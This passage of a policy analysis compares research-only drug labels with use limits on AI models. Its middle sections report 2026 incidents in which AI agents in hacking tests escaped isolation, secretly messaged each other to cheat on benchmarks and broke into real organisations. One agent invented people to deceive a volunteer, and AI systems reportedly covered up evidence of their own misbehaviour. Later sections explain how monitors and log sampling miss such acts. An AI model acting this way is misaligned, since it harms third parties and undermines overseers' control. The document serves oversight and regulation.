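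Laboratories are unlikely to be an important source of psilocybin, since people can get it elsewhere. US border officers made 8,349 seizures involving it between October 2017 and September 2023, and those in the final year weighed about 700 kilograms. Strict controls matter much more for a new opioid that people at only a few laboratories know how to make.

### Drugs shipped under a label

An unapproved drug that isn't a controlled substance can reach a laboratory with far less paperwork. A company normally needs the FDA's permission to ship such a drug for testing on people. The rules in eCFR exempt a drug intended solely for test-tube work or laboratory animals if the company ships it under section 312.160 of the drug regulations. FDA's *Drugs for investigational use in laboratory research animals or in vitro tests* gives the label's wording, which ends "Not for use in humans."

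The exemption also requires the shipper to take reasonable care to make sure that the recipient regularly does such tests and will actually use the drug for them. The shipper must record the recipient, date and quantity of each shipment. When the research ends, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the shipper must get unused supplies back or authorise another way of disposing of them that exposes nobody to the drug.

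Formally, the company has to check its customers, and the label only states what the company should already have established. But the company needs no approval before the first shipment, and the FDA receives no protocol to compare with what happens later. The official most likely to discover a false claim of research is one who happens to investigate the seller.

### Diagnostic tests for research only

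The FDA has a similar rule for diagnostic products, such as the chemicals a laboratory uses to detect a gene. Under section 809.10 of its device regulations, a company can sell a product still in the laboratory research phase without FDA review if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The company must not present the product as an effective diagnostic test.

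Hospital laboratories bought these products anyway and used them to test patients, often as ingredients in tests they designed themselves. Some had good reason to, because no approved test existed for many rare conditions. Sellers often knew about this use. They had contracts with hospitals, and a hospital that orders the same chemicals every week is probably testing patients rather than doing research.

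In its 2011 draft guidance, the FDA expected sellers to stop supplying laboratories that they knew were using research-only products on patients. Laboratories and manufacturers objected that patients would lose tests they relied on. The FDA dropped this expectation in the final guidance, published in November 2013, and said it would instead look at all the circumstances of a sale, including whether the seller advertised a clinical use or helped a laboratory validate the product for such use.

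The FDA had a real problem, because cutting off supplies could have harmed patients more than the untested products did. But the final version made it easier for a seller to know about clinical use and keep profiting from it, as long as the seller didn't encourage it. The draft had a different weakness, because a seller that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to ask. The drug rule handles this better by requiring the shipper to find out who the customer is.

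### Research peptides

The online trade in peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, shows most clearly how weak research-only labels are. Some peptides are approved medicines, such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Others, such as BPC-157, which people inject in the hope of healing injuries, have no FDA approval. Websites sell both kinds in vials labeled for research only, often to customers who have no laboratory.

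These sellers have a strong incentive not to check who their customers are. If 95 per cent of a seller's customers were injecting themselves with its products, it would lose nearly all its sales by asking for proof that they worked in a laboratory. Printing a research-only label instead lets the seller keep those sales and blame the customer when something goes wrong.

In December 2024 the FDA published warning letters to several sellers, including Summit Research Peptides and Swisschems. Their products included semaglutide and retatrutide, a weight-loss drug still in trials that no doctor could legally prescribe. The FDA used the sellers' marketing as evidence that they meant the products for people, and treated the products as unapproved drugs despite their research-only labels.

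The FDA's warning letters were legally sound but had limited effect. In a warning letter, the FDA asks a company to correct its conduct and threatens seizure or a court order if it doesn't. The agency has to find each website and build a case against it, while a seller can open another site within days. A seller can also keep medical claims off its own pages and let customers exchange advice on social media.

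Politics may also have weakened the deterrent. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025, had accused the FDA of suppressing peptides and promised to end this, so sellers had some reason to expect looser enforcement. If people should be able to buy these products, it would be better to permit the sales openly, with standards for purity and dosage, than to let a research label substitute for a decision about safety.

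### Signs of true purpose in an AI model

In all these cases, officials have to infer the purpose from what people do. They can look at who the customers are, how the seller advertises, how much it supplies and what help it gives. Some of these signs exist for AI models, but they are harder to see when a developer uses its own model.

If outsiders use the model through the developer's interface, the developer can see who they are. If the largest user of a research-only programme were an advertising agency, the developer would need to explain why. For internal use, the regulator would look at which staff have accounts. A model that only the safety team uses is probably a research model, while one that hundreds of product engineers use probably isn't. The developer can't claim not to know how its own staff use the model, as the seller of a diagnostic test can about its customers, because the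 developer is both supplier and customer. But once researchers have downloaded the weights and passed them on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, nobody has a list of the model's users.

Advertising is the easiest sign to use against a peptide seller, because an official can read its website. A model for internal use has no advertising, and the nearest equivalent is a message in which managers encourage engineers to use the model or set targets for how much code they write with it. Such messages would be excellent evidence, but a regulator would need either the legal power to see them or an employee willing to hand them over.

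Use of an AI model can be measured in requests and computing time. Suppose a safety team plans to run 2,000 test tasks 50 times each, or 100,000 runs. If the log shows three million runs, most of them on other teams' projects, the model has become a working tool rather than just a research subject. A regulator can also compare records, as a drug inspector does. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer can account for 650,000 chip-hours of approved work and 30,000 of idle time, the other 40,000 need explaining. This comparison would not reveal a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

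Limiting quantity also does less to limit harm for AI models than for drugs. A gram of an opioid contains a limited number of doses, so capping the amount limits the harm. But a single answer from a model could give a company a better way to train its next product, and a single successful attack could do more harm than thousands of failed ones. A low number of requests therefore does not make a model safe, although the number is useful evidence of purpose.

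When a company uses its own model internally, the support it provides may be the most informative sign of whether that use is still research. Researchers can usually tolerate an experimental model that stops working overnight. If the company assigns engineers to keep the model running at all hours, connects it to the systems that hold its product code, and trains other staff to use it, the company is relying on the model for its ordinary business. These steps leave records in work schedules, access permissions and budgets, which an inspector could check without understanding how the model works.

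An inspector also needs a stated purpose to compare these signs with, so a notice filed only when the model changes use would not be enough. Before the work starts, the developer could file a one-page protocol giving the purpose, the teams with access, the expected computing time and an end date. The developer would renew the protocol each year, as a Schedule I researcher does, and ask before going beyond it. The end date would address the most common excuse for keeping a research model in use, since a company that wanted to run the model after the experiment ended would have to give a new reason.

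## Whether limits on access to AI models hold

A protocol on file would help an inspector judge whether people still use a research model for research. But the developer would still have to keep out unapproved users, protect the weights, and stop a model that acts on its own from reaching systems outside its intended environment. Developers have failed at each of these tasks since 2023. The failures had different causes and can't all be reversed in the same way, so a regulator who treats them all as "leaks" will misjudge how much protection a use limit provides.

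### How structured access works

Anthropic publishes the rules of its scheme for security professionals, which gives them models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access is for ordinary security staff, including people who work alone. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows each one up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. The scheme works roughly as follows:

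1. **Vetting.** An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name and registration number. A red team adds evidence of its work, such as staff certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test.
2. **Permitted purposes.** Approval covers security work on the applicant's own systems, and serving customers needs a second approval. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and election interference.
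3. **Filters.** Programs called classifiers read requests and answers and block the forbidden ones. Anthropic adjusts them for each tier.
4. **Logging.** Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.
5. **Suspension.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Some of these steps are much firmer than others. Anthropic verifies identities, but it lets organisations attest to their own security controls, such as replacing access keys every seven days. It aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants beyond checking their identity. Some customers are also exempt from data retention, and eligible ones can keep that exemption for now, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has to catch misuse by these customers as it happens, because it will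 have no logs to review afterwards.

OpenAI has similar schemes for cybersecurity and biology. It introduced automated identity checks for its cyber programme in February 2026, and in August it divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers, according to Axios. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a specialised model, each with its own biological safeguards. OpenAI reviews each organisation's application to decide which tier it qualifies for. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology must describe themselves and their proposed uses, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A stated purpose is probably easier to check in biology than in cybersecurity, because a laboratory has premises, equipment and usually a safety committee that someone can contact.

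### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

These schemes grew out of earlier experiments, such as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. They did this without stealing anything from OpenAI, so better security there would not have prevented it.

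When OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model's weights private, put applicants on a waiting list and reviewed their products before launch. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

Meta chose a weaker arrangement for LLaMA, a family of language models announced in February 2023. Meta reviewed researchers' applications for the weights case by case, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept spreading. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned one into a chatbot for less than $600. In July Meta let nearly anyone download the next version.

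Weights sent to a large group of people will almost certainly leak. If 1,000 people each have a 0.5 per cent chance of passing on the file, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 per cent. Under structured access, a disloyal user can share a password, but the developer can cancel it.

### Dangerous data for a few researchers

Sharing files is less risky when only a few people receive them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other harmful proteins, working only on computers. The team wanted to test whether the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies would recognise the altered versions. The software missed many of them. The team helped improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

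The team gave the data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that releases them in tiers according to the hazard. Publishing all the data would have given anyone a list of sequences that had got past the screening, while withholding it would have stopped other scientists from checking the result. Scientists who apply for access must give their name, institution and purpose, and accept conditions on use. Microsoft funded an endowment to pay for the arrangement.

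If each of 20 recipients had the same 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the data, the risk of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent. That may be acceptable for a fixed set of sequences, since screening companies can update their software to recognise them, but it would be alarmingly high for the weights of a model that could keep designing new ones. The arrangement also has an advantage over most AI access schemes, because IBBIS has no product to sell and so has no commercial reason to approve a doubtful applicant.

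### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with launch partners that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the Mythos Preview model. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They reached the model through Anthropic's interface or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so several companies had to keep intruders out.

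The terms also restricted what partners could tell others, which hindered the project's purpose. Partners had asked for confidentiality before sharing sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. But a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software needs to warn the software's other users. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure, according to Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. The change was sensible, but it left fewer restrictions on the model's most hazardous outputs.

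Access then expanded quickly. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its general scheme. If 200 organisations each filled their 25 places, 5,000 people would have access at that level.

The lower tiers are open to many more. In April a security researcher working alone could get into Glasswing only through an approved organisation. By December the same researcher could apply for Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, with a paid account and a passport. The change is smaller than it sounds because Defense Access has tighter filters than the higher tiers. But a waiver limited to 50 organisations, like the one suggested for the invented company, would still have ended within months.

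### Unapproved users

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unapproved access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems.

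Despite the headline, nobody reported that the group had the weights. It could use the model only while Anthropic's systems gave it access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a breach was inevitable, which seems right. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that is only a guess, since the Discord group had an insider's help.

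The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same case, based on Anthropic's Risk Report published in August. In April an outsider warned the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms were using models beyond their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without filters for biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no model weights.

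The company responded quickly, but it had not noticed the problem for weeks. In both accounts, the weak point was a supplier's staff rather than an approved customer. A regulator assessing a use limit should therefore ask for a list of everyone with access to the model, including contractors and cloud providers.

There is some evidence that restricted models are misused less. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But those models were available for only part of the period and, in Mythos's case, to far fewer people. The case studies also exclude any misuse that the company didn't detect.

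### Eleven months without filters

In a larger failure, people whom Anthropic had allowed to use its models only with safeguards used them while some safeguards were off. According to The Next Web, the company's filters for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

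Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic thought that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them, for example in red-teaming, where workers try to get dangerous answers from a model.

The company later had a model read everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk.

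That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because Anthropic thought an attacker could have used red-teaming as cover. If 10 of the 378 transcripts had come from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few days.

In its previous Risk Report, Anthropic overlooked these platforms and called the risk from its models very low. It has since corrected the risk at that time to low, and it thinks similar problems it doesn't know about are more likely than it had assumed. A company can therefore honestly but mistakenly tell a regulator for most of a year that its filters are on.

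### Models that left their test environments

Testers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They usually turn off the filters that would block such behaviour in a product, so keeping the model confined depends almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment. In the summer of 2026, four organisations disclosed that models had acted outside their tests.

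The July break-in at Hugging Face involved many copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, along with some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents supposed to work separately and offline had found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents entered systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. In a separate case, a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one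 of its models* (2026).

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, involving six runs, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake. In the case with the widest reach, Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

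Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Properly closing the connection would have prevented all four cases, but a developer can't rely on the model to behave well when the isolation fails.

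Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company during a test with Irregular, and Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) again attributes the open connection to the testing partner's error. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed the company's internal systems. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter about the incident questioned how Meta decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards. In another of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that shared a name with its fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026).

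The **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)**, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so its *Incident Report* does not call the case an escape. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

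### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Case | First known unauthorised activity | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | May 2026 | A security alert on 19 July, after staff had seen parts of the activity in May and June | About two months |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | A search of old test runs on 23 and 24 July | About three months |
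| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | Collecting transcripts for an outside investigator in August | About seven months |
| AISI's tests | 25 July 2026 | A security alert on 28 July | Three days |

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its models. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the security response in July did not know how much this mattered. Axios reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in it. Better isolation alone would not fix the company's failure to connect these signals.

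Anthropic did not notice at the time that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the two organisations it could reach before publishing had not noticed either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs, they would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six harmful ones.

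AISI noticed much sooner because its security team was watching the traffic leaving its systems, although that monitoring was not designed for the test. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of the alert and told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part six days later, on 3 August.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without cyber safeguards to seal the test environment by default, confirm that it is sealed before each test, and make sure the task has a solution. They must also tell the model plainly what it may not touch, and must monitor each run as it happens. These are good conditions for a regulator to attach to any leniency for dangerous testing because they address the causes of the known failures.

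Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, were harmful. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included an unsanctioned action. The second rate is nearly 5,000 times the first, and neither is very useful as a general estimate.

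Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Anthropic's total also covered many kinds of test, whereas AISI ran one hard challenge and sometimes made it falsely appear impossible to complete within the rules. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

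The cases from different companies also overlap, because six of them (all four of Anthropic's, Meta's one case, and one of OpenAI's) happened in tests that Irregular had built or helped to run. These six may therefore be better evidence of one supplier's mistakes than of how often developers in general lose control of a test.

There is hardly any public information about internal use outside such tests. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised setting in the past year, and complained that the company's reply did not address this (Casar, 2026). Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence so far, and it is encouraging that it found only four serious cases. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only about 2 per cent of the transcripts, so it could have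 missed a model that misbehaved entirely inside the company's own network. The August Risk Report also disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

Thefts of model weights are the hardest to count, because a skilled thief leaves no trace. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported losing any weights in the incidents of 2026. Suppose ten developers had each gone two years without a theft, and would have noticed any that occurred. Even if each developer had a 14 per cent chance of a theft every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance that the whole group had none. A regulator therefore can't treat a short clean record as proof of good security, and would do better to test the developers' defences directly.

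## What outsiders can check

Outsiders need to know exactly what a developer claims before they can test its defences. A promise to keep a model confined combines at least four claims: that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, that only approved people use the model, that they use it only for approved purposes, and that no hazardous output has left the controlled setting. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

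Developers rarely state claims about limits on use separately from their other claims about risk. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra is mainly worried about claims that a model would not try to escape human control, for which no settled test exists. If a company made a claim about who logged in last week, that would be much easier to check.

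### Evidence for the four claims

No one can confirm the claim that no copy exists, but a single copy found on a public forum or a seized hard drive would refute it. Developers can also train a model to give odd replies to secret prompts, which helps them recognise a copy that someone else is running. The evidence supporting the claim is only indirect. The developer and its cloud suppliers have records of who opened the files and how much data left the building, but they might not know about a theft.

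To check that only approved people use the model, an inspector would want account lists and records of identity checks and logins. The developer holds most of these, but a cloud company may have the records for people who reach the model through its service. Nobody can tell from a login alone who used the account, though a customer is more likely than the developer or cloud company to know which of its staff share a password. An outsider can also test the approval process by applying for an account under an invented business name.

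To check the purpose of the work, an inspector needs records from both the developer and the customer. The developer has the text of each request, and the customer has, or should have, the letter in which a system's owner agreed to a test. By comparing the two, the inspector can find work that nobody authorised. But the inspector can't check intentions, which leave no record, and an engineer who studies a flaw for an honest client can later sell it.

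Hazardous outputs are the hardest to track. The developer knows what the model wrote and who received it, but the customer holds the evidence of what happened next, and a person can remember a useful idea and share it elsewhere. Finding the same information outside is weak evidence of a leak. If a criminal exploits a flaw that the model found a month ago, a customer may have leaked it, or the criminal may have discovered it independently.

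### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Copying leaves the original weights unchanged, so an inspector has to find the copy itself or traces of the copying. An encrypted copy on a disk in a drawer looks like random data, processes no requests and uses no electricity. To rule out such a copy, someone would have to search every storage device in the world at the same time, because the owner could otherwise move the disk somewhere already searched.

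Traces exist only where somebody was keeping records. Suppose a theft has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and the security team would notice 60 per cent of thefts. After a year in which the team noticed nothing, the chance that a thief has a copy is still about 4 per cent. Better monitoring would lower that figure but never bring it to zero. Recalling a copy raises the same problem, because someone who has to delete the weights can wipe a disk in front of an inspector but can't show that it held the only copy.

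A developer can show that copying a model's weights would have been difficult. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the data centre can send out no more than one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 83 days to get the weights out over the network. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter would cut this to about 21 days, which still gives the security team some time to notice. One gigabyte an hour is plenty for the text that a thousand approved users receive, so this limit suits a restricted model much better than a popular product.

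Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025. An inspector can test such a limit by trying to send out a dummy file the size of the model weights, and can check separately whether staff could carry the weights out on a drive. Regulators should ask for such demonstrations and distrust any certificate that no copy exists.

### Reading the logs

A log of requests and answers is the best evidence of who used a model and for what. Developers already keep such logs and search millions of them, but outsiders seldom read the ones that record customers' use. The main weakness of inspection is that violations may be rare and an inspector can read only a few sessions.

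Suppose 1 session in 10,000 breaks the limit, and an inspector reads 5,000 sessions at random. The chance that all of them comply with the limit is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent, so the inspector has a 39 per cent chance of finding any violation. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 30,000 sessions. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

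The inspector may also fail to recognise a violation, and somebody may have removed the relevant logs:

| Situation | Chance of finding a violation in 5,000 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are complete and the inspector recognises every violation | 39% | 30,000 |
| The inspector recognises half the violations | 22% | 60,000 |
| Someone has removed the logs of 80% of the violations | 10% | 150,000 |
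| Both problems occur | 5% | 300,000 |

If someone removes the log of every violation, outsiders can't find the violations by reading the remaining logs, however many they read. Random loss does much less damage because it removes violations and innocent sessions in equal proportion.

A clean inspection can still miss many violations. An inspector who reads 5,000 complete logs and finds nothing can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of violations is below about 1 in 1,670. If customers run a million sessions a month, there could be up to about 600 violations a month.

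Searching with a program is much more efficient. Suppose those million sessions include 100 violations, and a program flags 10,000 sessions that include 90 of them. An inspector who reads 500 of the flagged sessions, which takes about 17 hours, has about a 99 per cent chance of finding a violation. But the program may miss a kind of violation that its designers didn't foresee, and a developer that chooses the program can choose a lenient one, so outsiders should test it by planting violations of their own.

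Two such tests of internal monitoring took place in 2026, and both uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, sent one employee to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks. It later did the same at OpenAI, together with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

A developer can make deletions visible by including in each log entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, which is a short number computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. If someone removes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could recompute all the later fingerprints to hide the deletion, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. This doesn't help if the system never wrote the entry, as happened when a wrong setting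 at Anthropic switched off filters and logging together. Comparing the log with billing or computing records might reveal that gap.

An AI system could remove a log, just as a dishonest manager could. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. At the very least, an agent should not be able to edit the log of its own work.

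### Secure access for outside testers

Testers can also examine the model directly. A tester with a customer's account can try to get past the filters or use the model for something its rules forbid. Deeper access lets the tester study the model's internal calculations, or compare its weights with a fingerprint the developer gave the regulator earlier.

The more a tester can see, the more a thief could take by impersonating or bribing that tester. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, match six kinds of access to seven risks:

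- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- a bypass of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test has ended

They propose technical, procedural and contractual precautions for each risk, and say whether the developer, the tester or both should be responsible. The underlying rules come from ordinary computer security. A tester should get only the access the job requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if a break-in will happen.

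Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers, and Google supported the project. Their severity ratings are therefore based on informed judgement, not on a count of actual leaks. They also left government regulators out of the study, which is a significant gap for anyone considering the exchange, because a regulator that offers leniency may need deeper access than any private tester gets.

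Outside tests of finished models are already common, but their main weakness is that they come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model never sees.

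### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are meant to fill that gap. METR's work shows how quickly outside access has grown. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using drafts and further evidence that the company supplied in writing or in conversation. By early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

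Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff have this access, along with company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the other accounts.

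| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | A separate, narrower scope for each assessor, which only OpenAI can widen |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its assessments and Anthropic has no veto | They publish, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information, and METR may disclose whether this affected its findings | OpenAI may ask for the removal of non-public information, and Transluce and Apollo may explain the effect |
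| Who can end it | Anthropic offered the access voluntarily and no law obliges it to continue | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |

Anthropic's terms on access are clearly better than OpenAI's. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that the access it has is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that a more complete assessment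 should follow in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters a great deal for confinement, because customers and independent researchers never see those models. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering.

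Redaction has already mattered at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what was missing, so readers know how much was withheld. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much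 of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and answered "No". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority seems the most serious. Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because of what they find.

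None of the published scopes for assessors embedded at OpenAI covers weight security or customer vetting. Apollo is looking for models that secretly undermine human control, Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests, METR is examining behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire is helping to monitor and debug training. Apollo's work comes closest to checking a use limit, since it includes checking whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. A regulator that wanted embedded assessors to check the promised limits would have to give them different questions.

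### Accounting for computing power

Comparing a developer's declared work with its chip-hours relies on records that developers and cloud companies already keep for billing and scheduling. METR examined figures on training computation during its work at Anthropic, but outsiders do not routinely audit such records.

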